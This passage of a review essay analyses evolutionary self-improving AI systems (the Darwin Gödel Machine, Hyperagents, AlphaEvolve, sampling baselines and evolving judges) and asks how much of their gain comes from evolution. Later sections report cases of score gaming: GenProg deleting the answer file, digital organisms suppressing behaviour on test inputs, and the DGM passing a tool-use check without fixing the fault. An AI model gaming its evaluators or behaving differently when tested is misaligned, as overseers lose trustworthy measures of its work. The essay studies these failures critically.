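The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates how much the agent's judgement improved. As Zhang and colleagues say, the starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format. Random guesses in the right format would score about 0.5, so the improvement in judgement is closer to 0.2 than to 0.7.

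This also affects the comparison with a fixed improver. Zhang and colleagues conclude that sustained progress requires both an evolving improver and an archive, and the differences from the two reduced versions are statistically significant. But the median score with the starting improver was zero, so in most runs 100 rounds didn't produce an agent that scored anything on the test. An engineer could probably have corrected the format in minutes. The experiment shows that evolution can improve a very poor improver, but leaves open whether it can improve a good one.

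The DGM with the customised prompt is a stronger baseline, because people adapted its diagnosis step to the new tasks. Hyperagents had higher median scores on both tasks, but the differences weren't statistically significant, so the evolved improver may have done about as well as one adapted by hand. This is the closest the experiments come to testing sense (c), but it isn't a direct test, because the agents in the customised DGM were also improving themselves and the researchers had no particular reason to spend weeks perfecting its prompt.

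### Does a better improver work on new tasks?

The olympiad-grading experiment described earlier tested whether the improvement process can evolve too. Zhang and colleagues took improvers that had evolved in the searches on papers and robots and kept them fixed during the test. These improvers achieved a median gain of 0.63, compared with none for the original.

The transferred programs had two parts, so the gain could have come from either. Zhang and colleagues separated them:

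| What they transferred | Median gain after 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| Only the part that does the task | 0.10 |
| Only the improver | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the improver. By contrast, agents from the customised DGM produced no gain when Zhang and colleagues transferred them to the DGM's version of the same test. Part of the 0.62 again comes from learning the answer format. The grader must choose one of four grades, so random guessing in the right format would score about 0.25.

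The evolved improvers had acquired useful tools. One kept a table of scores and calculated whether recent versions were better than earlier ones. Another stored written notes between rounds. One note recorded that version 55 was the most accurate at reviewing papers but rejected too many, that version 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine their strengths. Human engineers keep similar records, which are useful on almost any task. This probably explains why the improvers transferred so well.

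A longer experiment suggests that the advantage may not last. Zhang and colleagues ran the full search on mathematical grading for 200 rounds, this time allowing the improvers to keep changing. The search progressed faster when it started from transferred hyperagents than when it started from the original agent, but the final scores were 0.640 and 0.610, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

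The search also improved a program that was already good. Starting from a transferred improver and an existing human-made grader, it raised accuracy on the full set of olympiad solutions from 56.1% to 60.1%. The average size of the grading errors barely changed, falling from 0.178 to 0.175.

### Is the improvement speeding up?

A system that improves its own improver might make faster and faster progress, but it doesn't have to. Suppose the first round of changes adds 10 points to a score, and each later round adds 80% as much as the round before. The score keeps rising, but the total gain can never exceed

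$$\frac{10}{1-0.8}=50\ \text{points.}$$

Progress speeds up only if each round adds more than the last. That might not happen even if the improver gets better every time, because the easiest improvements usually come first.

Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish self-accelerating or unlimited improvement. They fixed the language model, the tasks, the evaluator and the number of rounds. In the main experiments they also fixed the rule for choosing parents, although a preliminary experiment let hyperagents change it. They kept these parts fixed so that runs would be comparable and candidates couldn't tamper with their own scores. Lenat protected part of Eurisko for much the same reason.

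Scores on a fixed set of tasks are a poor way to look for acceleration, since they can't go above 100% and the last few points are often the hardest. A better test would take improvers from many stages of a long search, give each the same starting program and the same number of attempts on new tasks, and compare their gains. The transfer experiment made this comparison for the original improver and one evolved improver from each run, which is enough to show that improvers can get better, but not whether the gains grow or shrink from one generation to the next.

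## How much of the gain comes from evolution?

When an evolutionary search raises a score, the gain may have other causes. The language model might have written the winning program anyway if asked often enough. The researchers might have set up the problem so well that any search would have succeeded, or the winning program might just have been lucky in its test. To find out, researchers can change one part of the system, or most drastically remove the evolution, and keep the rest the same.

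### Sampling without evolution

Yonatan Gideoni, Sebastian Risi and Yarin Gal did this in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, which they released in February 2026. They tried two very simple methods:

- Independent sampling gives the language model the same prompt up to 2,000 times, runs all the programs and keeps the best.
- Sequential sampling asks for 20 programs, puts three of those that ran without errors into the prompt for the next 20, and starts again from scratch after ten generations.

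Sequential sampling picks the three programs at random, regardless of their scores. Programs can inherit ideas from earlier ones, but the method selects by score only once, when it returns the best program. Independent sampling produces a single generation of 2,000 candidates without inheritance, so choosing the best one supplies at most 11 bits of information.

Gideoni and colleagues compared these methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine of the mathematical problems that AlphaEvolve had tackled. Each method had $20 per problem, used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and got a prompt with very little mathematical advice. Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and independent sampling did so on four. ShinkaEvolve was probably set up well, because Gideoni did part of the work at Sakana AI, which developed the system, and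 its lead author helped with the runs. However, they could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so a second run might change the count.

The table shows five of the nine problems. Higher is better except in the last row.

| Problem | Record before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Sequential sampling | Independent sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles in a square | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.63590 | 2.632 |
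| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Placing 11 points in a triangle | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0365 | 0.0334 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1447 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1178 | 1.1237 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

In circle packing, independent sampling came within 0.002 of the old record, so the model could write a program that nearly matched it without seeing any earlier attempt. Only the methods that built on earlier programs broke the record, so evolution may add very little to a score and still determine whether the result is a discovery.

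Evolution alone can't explain AlphaEvolve's lead on the sphere problem, which looks like the best evidence for evolution. AlphaEvolve reached 593 and the simple methods only 438, but ShinkaEvolve, which also evolves its programs, reached only 402. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown but was probably much larger than $20, and it had more mathematical background to work from. Evolution may need a large budget to show its advantage, because independent sampling gains less from each additional attempt.

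Gideoni and colleagues got similar results on two kinds of programming contest. With 50 programs per method, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimisation tasks. In ten machine-learning competitions, sequential sampling beat AIDE, an evolutionary system built for such competitions, on six, while independent sampling matched or beat it on only two. Seeing earlier programs seems to matter more in these competitions than in mathematics. First drafts almost never ran, so the researchers had to let the model use error messages to debug its programs in both simple methods.

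### How people set up the problem

The uncertainty inequality is an example of how much can depend on decisions made before the search begins. It concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the same function as a mixture of waves. The problem is, roughly, to find how close to zero both can stop taking negative values. Every suitable function gives an upper bound on an unknown constant, and the aim is to find one that makes this bound as low as possible.

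AlphaEvolve used a formulation from an earlier mathematics paper, which builds the function from four standard pieces. The search chooses how much of each to use. With this formulation, all the methods in the table lowered the limit only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight pieces and rescaled them to avoid rounding problems. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482. Changing the formulation lowered the limit about twenty times as much as searching within the old one had.

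A restrictive formulation can also limit every method. When the researchers limited the circles in the packing problem to a radius of 0.1, all three methods stopped at 2.514. On these problems, even a simple method often found close to the best solution in the search space. People designed both formulations. A search could in principle change its own formulation, but then something would have to check that it was still solving the original problem.

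Hints in the prompt also affected the results. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for circle packing advises it, for example, to use circles of different sizes and pay attention to the corners. ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs with this advice and in one of three without it. Both simple methods did worse with the same prompt. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that someone wrote the prompt after seeing which mistakes ShinkaEvolve often made. If so, a comparison in which each system uses its own prompt partly measures how much work people put into the prompts.

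### Selection by luck

Selection can also produce an apparent gain where there is no real one. Suppose a search writes 50 scaffolds that are all equally good and would each solve 30% of problems in the long run. It tests each once, and the result has a random error with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The highest of 50 such errors is typically about 2.25 standard deviations above zero, so the best scaffold will appear to score about

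$$30+2.25\times 4=39\%.$$

The search seems to have gained 9 points. If someone tests the winner again, it will score about 30% on average.

In practice the scaffolds will differ in true accuracy, so part of the gain will be real. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points, the measured scores will have a standard deviation of 5, and the winner will appear to score about 41%. As with the breeder's equation, the real share of its lead is the ratio of the true variance to the measured variance, or 9/25. Its true accuracy will therefore be about 34%, and the gain should be reported as 4 points rather than 11.

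Gideoni and colleagues found this problem when they evolved scaffolds for AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. They used ADAS, ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling to write scaffolds for GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. During the searches, they tested scaffolds on the 30 questions from 2024, three times each, and they held out the 2025 questions for the final test. For comparison, they took a majority vote over five or ten of the model's answers to each question.

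All three methods chose scaffolds that did worse than the majority vote on the 2025 questions. The scaffolds' accuracy fell by more than 10 points from one year to the next, while the majority vote's fell by only about 5. The 2025 questions were probably harder, which would account for about 5 points of the scaffolds' drop. Luck can explain much of the rest. Judging by the paper's figures, the random error with three repetitions is about 2 points, enough to make the best of 50 equally good scaffolds look 4 or 5 points better than it is. After ten repetitions, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold beat the one from independent sampling 49% of the time.

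Testing the leading candidates again before choosing between them removes the false gain. When Gideoni and colleagues gave the top 20% of the independently sampled scaffolds more tests, they found one that did about as well as the majority vote over ten answers. The search had still only roughly matched a method that takes a few lines to write.

### What selection adds

Selection may still be useful. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) tests a method that uses selection and almost nothing else. Hill Sampling keeps only the best program found so far. In each round, a language model generates 64 or 512 edited versions of that program, and the best of them replaces it if it scores at least as well. This is nearly the same as the (1+1) EA, the simplest algorithm for matching strings of digits, except that a language model makes the changes and each round produces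 many edited copies instead of one.

The researchers compared methods that made the same number of calls to open models with 20 to 32 billion weights. In circle packing, only versions of Hill Sampling reached the top score. Its best packing scored 2.63598 after 14 rounds, or about 7,000 programs, slightly better than AlphaEvolve's 2.63586. Hill Sampling also did best on a problem of Paul Erdős about how little two functions can overlap, again narrowly beating AlphaEvolve. Repeatedly editing the original program, without building on improvements, did worse on both problems.

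On the third problem, sums and differences of sets, all the methods got stuck at about 96% of AlphaEvolve's score. Beck and colleagues think the starting program misled the model, because the program searched only whole numbers below 250, while the best known sets contain numbers that may run into the millions. If so, selection failed to correct the error. A run without that program, using a different model and a hint about what good sets look like, reached 99%. Switching models also improved the result on the Erdős problem.

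Beck and colleagues then tried to improve Hill Sampling on the Erdős problem by adding parts of more elaborate systems. They kept several top programs instead of one, added programs chosen at random or for being different, divided the population into 64 groups, and showed the model what its code had printed. None of these changes gave a significant advantage, and most made the average result worse. They also used evolution strategies to adjust the model's weights. This raised the average quality of its programs but lowered the quality of the best one, which is what matters in a search for records.

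That seems to conflict with the DGM's results, where the archive mattered most. But without its archive the DGM could lose its best agent, while Hill Sampling always keeps its best program. The DGM still scored about 10 points lower when it always built on its best agent, so variety may matter more for coding agents than for packing circles. This evidence is thin because each version of the DGM had only one SWE-bench run. Hill Sampling's results come from three runs per method on three problems.

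Showing a model its earlier work can even make its results worse. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, took the search loop from ADAS and changed only which earlier agents the model saw before writing a new one. The table gives average accuracy (%) over three runs on four sets of questions.

| What the model saw | Best agent during the search | The same agent on a held-out test |
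|---|---|---|
| Seven starting agents and every agent written since, as in ADAS | 55.0 | 52.2 |
| Only the seven starting agents | 60.0 | 55.9 |
| The seven best agents so far | 60.3 | 55.2 |

The best starting agent scored 49.0% on the held-out test, so the search did improve on what people had written. But it got the full improvement by starting fresh each time, using nothing from earlier attempts. Showing the model only the best seven agents worked better than showing it all of them, perhaps because a long list of mediocre agents gives it little useful guidance. It still worked no better than starting fresh. El and colleagues also found that the agents written from a fresh start together solved a wider range of questions. On two of the four sets, the designed agents would pay back their design cost only after about 15,000 questions, and on the other two they never would.

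A simple search can also compete with an elaborate one in proving theorems. George Tsoukalas and colleagues published results in 2026 from a system that *h1* (2026) calls AlphaProof Nexus. According to *OEIS Open* (2026), the full version of the system evolves a population of proof sketches, which are proofs that a computer accepts except for marked gaps. A Gemini model revises a sketch using the proof checker's error messages and can pass single gaps to AlphaProof. The search ends when a sketch has no gaps. Gideoni and colleagues report that Tsoukalas's team found a very simple pipeline competitive with AlphaEvolve at this work, even with budgets of hundreds of dollars per experiment. This is some evidence that the success of simple methods isn't limited to $20 budgets.

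### Does selection need a language model?

If much of the gain comes from selection, random mutations might be enough. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues, 2026) tested this on error-correcting codes for quantum computers. Such a code spreads protected qubits over a larger number of physical ones. Its distance is the smallest number of physical errors that can change the protected information without being detected. A code with distance 2 can detect a single error but can't correct it, while one with distance 12 can correct any five errors.

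Language models evolved programs that write codes for protecting qubits on grids of different sizes. For comparison, the researchers ran a genetic algorithm, a traditional evolutionary search that uses random mutations, on the same kind of program. They scored each method by adding up the largest number of protected qubits it achieved on each of eight grids. The genetic algorithm scored 1,037 on average after 14,000 tests, while the best program from the language models scored 704 after 213,000. Random guessing scored about 300.

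So the genetic algorithm won easily, but only on this score. All its codes had a distance of 2 or less, which makes them useless for correcting errors. The search with language models found codes with distance 12. But the comparison was unfair to the genetic algorithm because its score did not reward distance, while the language models received estimates of it, although these were sometimes twelve times too high.

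The language models' largest single gain came from a strategy that one of them generated on its own, and Cruz-Benito and colleagues doubt that random edits could have produced it. Yet the codes from that strategy never had a distance above 4. The distance-12 codes with the simplest checks came from a pattern that people had written into the starting program. The experiment shows that random mutation can be very efficient when the representation suits the problem, but not whether the genetic algorithm would have found useful codes if its score had rewarded them.

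### Do agents repair the failures they see?

In the DGM, a language model reads about a failed task before the agent changes its code. The rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench may therefore come from the system working out what went wrong and fixing it. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026), a single-author preprint from October, tests this explanation with the DGM's public logs.

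The test follows the same idea as Luria and Delbrück's experiment with bacteria. The DGM shows the model one task that the parent agent failed, usually picked at random. Suppose the parent failed 30 tasks and its child solves three of them. If it made no difference which failure the model saw, the chance that the task it saw is among those three would be 10%. If the model identified and fixed the cause of the failure, the chance should be higher. Such a change would be a directed mutation, one more likely to repair the failure that prompted it than other failures.

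He could test 145 changes in this way. They repaired 12 of the failures that had prompted them, while 16.4 repairs would be expected by chance. The repair rate was 8.3% for these failures and 11.6% for the parents' other failures. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the explanation implies that the first rate should be higher. The test had a 96% chance of detecting an advantage of 10 percentage points and a 72% chance of detecting one of 6, so a small advantage could still exist.

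A typical change repaired about seven of 58 SWE-bench tasks and broke about six. The average effect was therefore close to zero, but individual changes varied widely. After allowing for noise in the tests, He estimates that their true effects had a standard deviation of about 6.4 points. If the average is zero, half the changes help, and those add about 5 points on average. Six successive helpful changes would take an agent from 20% to 50%, if selection could identify them.

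He checked this with simulations in which changes had zero effect on average. The simulations used the DGM's rules for choosing parents, and the noise and share of working children he had measured in each run.

| Version | Best score in the real run | Median best score in simulations | Range of 90% of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50% | 51% | 37–65% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39% | 44% | 31–59% |
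| No archive | 23% | 24% | 23–27% |

Selection can therefore produce the whole rise even when the changes are, on average, no better than neutral. The version without an archive made similar changes but did not select them by score, and it hardly improved. This is good evidence that selection is powerful, and it weakens the case for taking the rise as proof that the agents understand their mistakes. It doesn't prove that the real changes had no useful direction, because He's simulations took their inputs from the same runs they were meant to reproduce.

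The language model still contributes a lot, since changes that help as often as they hurt are much better than random mutations. A change can also be useful without being directed at a particular failure. The DGM's prompt asks for a general improvement, and the agent that writes the code never sees the failed task. Early in the SWE-bench run, three different failures led to the same proposal, to let agents edit a few lines of a file instead of rewriting all of it. That would help with almost any task, so it wouldn't show up in He's test. Reading about failures might have prompted good general ideas, or the model might have had them anyway.

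### When feedback helps

In other experiments, he showed the failed question and the correct answer to the model that makes the changes. The model, Qwen3-4B, is small enough to run on a laptop, and it revised a page of its own instructions. This time the changes were directed, and they corrected the failed answer in 14 of 27 cases, compared with 7.6 expected by chance.

The revised instructions still scored 19 points lower on average. The model often rewrote a line that required short reasoning and a particular answer format, and then it ran out of space or used the wrong format. But when He had planted mistakes in the instructions, such as a rule to round results to the nearest ten, a single repair could fix many failures, and revising them raised the score by 5.4 points on average.

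In a second experiment, He protected the line about the answer format and compared two kinds of feedback. Qwen3-4B fixed a failed question 20 percentage points more often when it was shown that failure than when it was shown another of the same type. For Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model of similar size, the difference was 7 points and not statistically significant. Scores on held-out questions rose mainly where many failures had a common cause that the model could edit. Three search procedures, including GEPA, raised Qwen's held-out accuracy by 13 to 15 points with the planted rounding rule, but none helped without it.

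These experiments used small models and mostly artificial mistakes, but they suggest why GEPA did well on some tasks and achieved little on others. Feedback helps if the failures share a cause in something the search can change. AgenticEvolve's gains fit this too, since its agent found one cause for most of the wasted space in its bins. However, the gains don't always come from the feedback. He cites a study by Melcer and colleagues in which prompt optimisation worked about as well with deliberately wrong feedback.

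### Did the improver get better?

On SWE-bench, the DGM gained 11 points more when agents edited themselves than when the original agent made every change. An analysis by He casts doubt on whether this difference came from agents becoming better at improving agents. If they had, changes made by better agents should have raised scores by more, but the analysis found no sign of this. In the full run, the average effect of a change fell over the generations.

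The two runs differed in the share of attempts that produced a working agent. On SWE-bench, that share rose from 43% in the first half of the run to 55% in the second when agents edited themselves, but fell from 42% to 23% when the original agent made every change. The original agent seems to have had increasing trouble with code that no longer resembled its own, while the evolving agents did not. Having more working children to select from would raise the best score even if the children were no better on average.

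This benefit is real but limited. If 43% of a system's attempts work, that share can rise by a factor of at most 2.3, to 100%. The benefit also falls far short of sense (c), being better than the designer at making improved systems. The evolved improvers in *Hyperagents* are stronger evidence for (c) because they produced larger gains on a new task, although their starting point was very weak.

### Why the shares don't add up

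The gain can't be split into separate shares for the model and for selection, because the parts depend on each other. In the DGM, removing the archive reduced the 30-point gain by 27 points, and keeping the improver fixed reduced it by 11. These reductions add up to 38 points, which is more than the whole gain. Selection only helps if some of the changes are good, and keeping those changes increases how much they contribute.

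The evidence allows a rough ranking of the sources of gain for each kind of task. In the mathematical problems, the language model and the formulation matter most. Building on the best program so far often adds a little more, and elaborate population management has added nothing measurable at small budgets. In self-modifying agents, selection matters most, and the improver's own evolution adds less. For scaffolds, much of the reported gain can disappear when someone repeats the tests. Elaborate population management would be most likely to help in AlphaEvolve's largest searches, but nobody outside Google can run the same comparison on those.

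None of this affects sense (a), finding results that the designers couldn't find, because a new record still counts if it comes from repeated sampling. The source of the gain matters more for predicting future progress. If most of the gain comes from the language model, searches will improve about as fast as models do. If it comes from selection, more computing and better tests could get better results from the same model. Where the formulation of the problem sets the limit, progress still depends on people who understand the problem well enough to reformulate it.

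## What happens when the score is wrong?

Retesting exposes candidates that scored well by luck, but not those that score well because of a consistent flaw in the evaluator. Offspring inherit whatever triggers the flaw, so selection spreads it through the population just as it would spread a real improvement. A held-out test won't reveal the problem either if the same evaluator scores it.

A more powerful search makes such a flaw more harmful. Suppose the true quality of candidates follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. Suppose also that, regardless of their quality, one candidate in 10 gets at least 10 undeserved points, one in 100 gets at least 20, one in 1,000 gets at least 30, and so on. The search keeps the candidate with the highest total. The table shows how far a typical winner lies above a candidate of average quality with no undeserved points.

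| Candidates tested | Lead due to quality | Lead due to error | Error's share | Quality lead with a perfect evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 7 | 35% | 15 |
| 100 | 20 | 13 | 39% | 25 |
| 1,000 | 22 | 21 | 48% | 32 |
| 10,000 | 23 | 30 | 57% | 38 |
| 1,000,000 | 23 | 50 | 69% | 48 |

Increasing the number of candidates from 10,000 to a million raises the winning score by 20 points but barely improves the winner's quality, because very high quality becomes rare faster than large errors do. Candidates at least 30 points better than average are 17 times as rare as those at least 20 points better, and candidates at least 40 points better are another 43 times as rare. Each additional 10 undeserved points makes an error only 10 times as rare. A very high score is therefore more likely to come from a large error than from very high quality.

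The result depends on how common large errors are. If errors also followed a bell curve, they would account for the same share of the winning candidate's lead however many candidates the search tested. But designers seldom know in advance how common large errors are, because they would have fixed any flaws they knew about.

### Creatures that fell over instead of jumping

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers whose evolutionary searches surprised them. In one, Peter Krcah tried to evolve simulated creatures that could jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground, and got creatures with a heavy head on top of a long, thin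 pole. These scored nearly ten times better than before, still without jumping, by kicking off, falling head first and swinging their foot high into the air.

Another story concerns GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty software. One set of tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In a different experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct answers in a file. One candidate deleted the file, and it and others then received full marks.

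Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant separately and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. But the test always used the same inputs, and the organisms evolved to stop copying themselves whenever they received those inputs. When he varied the inputs, they evolved to use their faster method only some of the time, so some passed by chance. He finally solved the problem by tracking how fast each line of descent copied itself in the main population.

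Random changes produced all these candidates and selection kept them, so no program had to intend to cheat. A loophole is often simpler than the task. For example, returning an empty list takes one line of code, while sorting correctly takes several. The stories can't show how often this happens, because the editors picked the most striking from 90 submissions. The editors do say that the field's most common surprise is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected.

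The problem remains when language models write the changes. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that in some cases the system got a perfect score on a check for made-up tool use without fixing the fault. The researchers discovered this from the system's record of changes.

### Numerical loopholes in mathematics

Mathematics has exact answers, but a computer often checks them only approximately. Georgiev and colleagues ran into this on the first of the 67 problems they tried. The task was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. The score was the smallest overlap for any shift between 0 and 1, divided by the square of the area under the function. Mathematicians had proved that this ratio can't exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one with an impossibly high score.

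The checker estimated areas numerically. Such methods typically measure a function's height at a limited number of points, so they can miss what happens in between. For example, the function sin²(10πx) has an average height of one half but is zero at every multiple of 0.1. A checker that sampled only those points would calculate an area of zero. When the checker underestimates a function's area, the ratio comes out too large, and selection favours that function.

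Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only step functions with a fixed step width. Such a function is constant across each step, so a program can calculate the area under it exactly by adding up rectangles. With this restriction, AlphaEvolve improved the records on several closely related problems.

They tightened other checkers in different ways. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds numbers after about 16 digits, so for some problems they wrote a slower checker that uses exact fractions. When a problem required checking a curve at many points, they used a coarse set of points during the search and a finer one afterwards. The coarse set keeps the search fast, but much of the computing time may go to candidates that fail the final check.

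For the 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, the search minimised their total overlap. Rounding makes an overlap of exactly zero hard to reach, so the researchers accepted a total below about 10⁻²⁰ and used a mathematical argument to show that an arrangement this close to zero overlap can be turned into an exact one. Their strictest check was the formal proof for Kakeya sets in three dimensions. They checked the proofs in four and five dimensions by hand, and the four-dimensional one was too difficult for AlphaProof.

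Sometimes a correct result looks suspicious because the researchers have made a mistake. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to confirm the exact conditions under which an inequality about polynomials holds. They expected counterexamples in a region where the search found none, because they had forgotten that the roots of these polynomials must add up to zero. Some of the counterexamples they had in mind needed real roots of equal size, and an odd number of those can't add up to zero. Another mathematician later proved the corrected inequalities.

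### What different subjects allow

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) points out that systems like AlphaEvolve can work only in subjects that have evaluators. A reliable evaluator gives strong grounds for accepting a result, but reliability varies greatly between subjects.

Scores based on proofs and exact calculations are the safest. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* collects problems that are hard to solve but whose answers a program can check without a formal proof. The main remaining risk is that someone has stated the problem incorrectly. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from the definitions it received, but not that those definitions match what the mathematician meant.

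Software tests cover only part of a program's behaviour. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and its tests may try a few dozen. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) collected the failed attempts at difficult programming tasks that came closest to working. These attempts passed 91% of the tests on average, so a less thorough set of tests would probably have accepted some of them.

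Some work, such as a research paper, has no test that shows whether it is good, so a search has to rely on people or on a model that imitates their judgments. People are too slow to judge thousands of candidates. Models are fast enough, but researchers have found that models tend to favour long answers and their own writing, and that the order of the answers affects their judgments.

Iacob and colleagues ran one search for better paper-writing agents with a reviewer that never changed. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers in the set used to score the writing agent, so it could no longer guide the search. Only half of the human papers in their data had been good enough for a conference.

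### Evolving the judge as well

The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which Iacob and colleagues released in June 2026 and later revised, evolves evaluators along with the agents they judge. Its name comes from the biologist Leigh Van Valen's hypothesis that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. It uses the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search and adds a procedure for changing the judge:

1. Each candidate in the archive is a hyperagent that also contains an evaluator, which the improver can edit like the rest of the code.
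2. The search runs in stages. During each stage, one frozen evaluator judges the agents' work, while the search tests rival evaluators on a fixed set of examples with known answers. This set is the ground-truth anchor.
3. At the end of the stage, the evaluator with the best record on the anchor takes over. The current one stays if there is a tie.
4. After a change, the search deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, because a mark from a lenient judge doesn't mean the same as one from a strict judge. It judges old candidates again only when it returns to them.

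The procedure is cautious about evaluators with short records. If an evaluator has given $S$ right answers and $F$ wrong ones on the anchor, its rating is the 5th percentile of the distribution

$$\text{Beta}(1+S,\ 1+F)$$

An evaluator with 80 right answers out of 100 gets a rating of about 73%. A rival with 9 out of 10 has a higher success rate but a rating of only about 64%, so it has to do well on more examples before it can replace the first evaluator.

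The standard for checking reviewers and graders depends on the subject. Paper reviewers must match real decisions to accept or reject papers, proof graders must match human marks for olympiad solutions, and code reviewers must tell accepted patches from rejected ones. In programming, ordinary tests also check the code that agents write, so the reviewer is only a second source of information.

The table compares the best agents from this search with the best from a similar search whose judge stayed fixed.

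| Task | Fixed judge | Evolving judge | Final scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult programming tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% | Tests on 28 tasks |
| Programming exercises | 69.9% | 71.7% | Tests on 166 tasks |
| Writing papers (share accepted) | 21.8% | 40.5% | Four AI reviewers |
| Writing proofs (average mark out of 7) | 3.73 | 4.33 | Three AI graders |

The programming results come from real tests, but the gains are only two tasks out of 28 and three out of 166. It is also doubtful that the code reviewer helped much with the difficult tasks. Every reviewer before the last one accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the tests, and the search had already produced its best coder before the last reviewer took over. The last reviewer was clearly better, accepting 21% of failing patches, but it also accepted only 35% of passing ones.

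The improvement in papers is much larger. All four AI reviewers accepted more papers from the new writer, including an older reviewer that had no part in the search, though it accepted only 5%. No human expert read the papers, so the result may partly reflect preferences that AI reviewers share.

One of the three graders for proofs had evolved together with the winning agent. Without that grader, the agent's average falls to 4.03, which is still better than the 3.60 from the search with a fixed judge but slightly below the 4.08 of a human-designed proof-writing system. With only 20 problems, none of these differences is conclusive.

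The evidence that the judges improved is somewhat better, because human marks provide an independent check. In a separate experiment with 548 marked solutions, the grader from the full system agreed with the human mark 67.3% of the time, compared with 56.0% for a grader from a search that never replaced its judge. But another version with a fixed judge reached 65.7%, so replacing the judge may not have been essential.

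### Can a judge improve without an anchor?

An anchor keeps a judge reliable, but it also limits how good the judge can become. Suppose people labelled the anchor's examples and were right 90% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with only 90% of the labels. A worse judge that had learned the labellers' habitual mistakes might agree with 95% and would replace the perfect judge. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a good anchor confines judges to matching its labels, and that improving on those labels requires additional objectives.

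One such objective rewarded paper reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that earlier reviewers had accepted. The search collected these papers each time the reviewer changed. Half of a reviewer's score came from accuracy on accepted human papers, a quarter from accuracy on rejected human papers, and a quarter from rejecting the collected AI papers. The winning reviewer accepted human and AI papers at about the same rate, roughly 30%. The search with a fixed judge had produced a reviewer that accepted AI papers up to 1.9 times as often as human ones.

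The new reviewer was therefore less biased towards AI writing, but it agreed with 80% of the real decisions, compared with 88% for the reviewer from the other search. The objective also assumes that the collected papers deserved rejection, which nobody checked. If some were good, the search rewarded reviewers for making mistakes. The experiment shows that an extra objective can change a judge's standards, but not that the new standards are better than those of the people who made the original decisions.

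There is a case for removing the anchor altogether, because a judge can discover some of its own mistakes without an answer key. If it accepts both an argument for a claim and an argument against it, at least one verdict must be wrong. Mathematicians have improved their own standards in this way. In 1821, Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a proof that a convergent sum of continuous functions is always continuous. Niels Henrik Abel pointed out in 1826 that some sums of sine waves are exceptions, and later mathematicians worked out which step had failed without an outside authority to give them the correct answer.

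A search could reward judges for being consistent in this sense. It could also insert an error into a sound proof and reward judges that detect it. Because finding a mistake is often easier than writing a good argument, a judge might eventually catch errors that its designer would miss. Self-rewarding language models judge their own answers during training to try to improve without outside evaluation.

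The main objection is that a judge can be consistent and still be wrong. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer essay never contradicts itself. If agents and judges evolve only in response to each other, the agents will write longer essays, the judges that prefer them will do well, and nobody could detect the problem from the scores. Iacob and colleagues cite research that found this kind of drift in models that reward themselves, and other work suggesting that models don't reliably correct their own mistakes without outside feedback. Ashby's argument leads to the same conclusion, because a closed loop receives no new information about anything outside it.

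The examples in favour also rely more on outside checks than they seem to. Abel's exceptions were convincing because anyone could calculate the sums. Whoever plants an error knows where it is, so planted errors provide a small answer key, but a judge that learns to find them may still miss the subtler errors that occur naturally. In mathematics, these checks are strong enough that a judge could probably improve a lot without human verdicts. In philosophy, two people can be consistent and still disagree about which premises to accept, so checking for consistency would eliminate some bad judges but wouldn't identify the best one.

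An anchor can also consist of real outcomes instead of the designer's opinions. A search could score judges on how well they predict whether an experiment will replicate or a forecast will come true. The designer may not know these outcomes in advance, so a judge selected on them could become better than its designer. But outcomes can take years to arrive, and many questions about which arguments are good never produce any.

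## What does the search cost today?

A reliable evaluator is often an expensive one, and a search has to pay for it again with every candidate. If a search tests $N$ candidates, and each costs $p$ to propose and $s$ to score, then

$$\text{total cost} = N\,(p+s)$$

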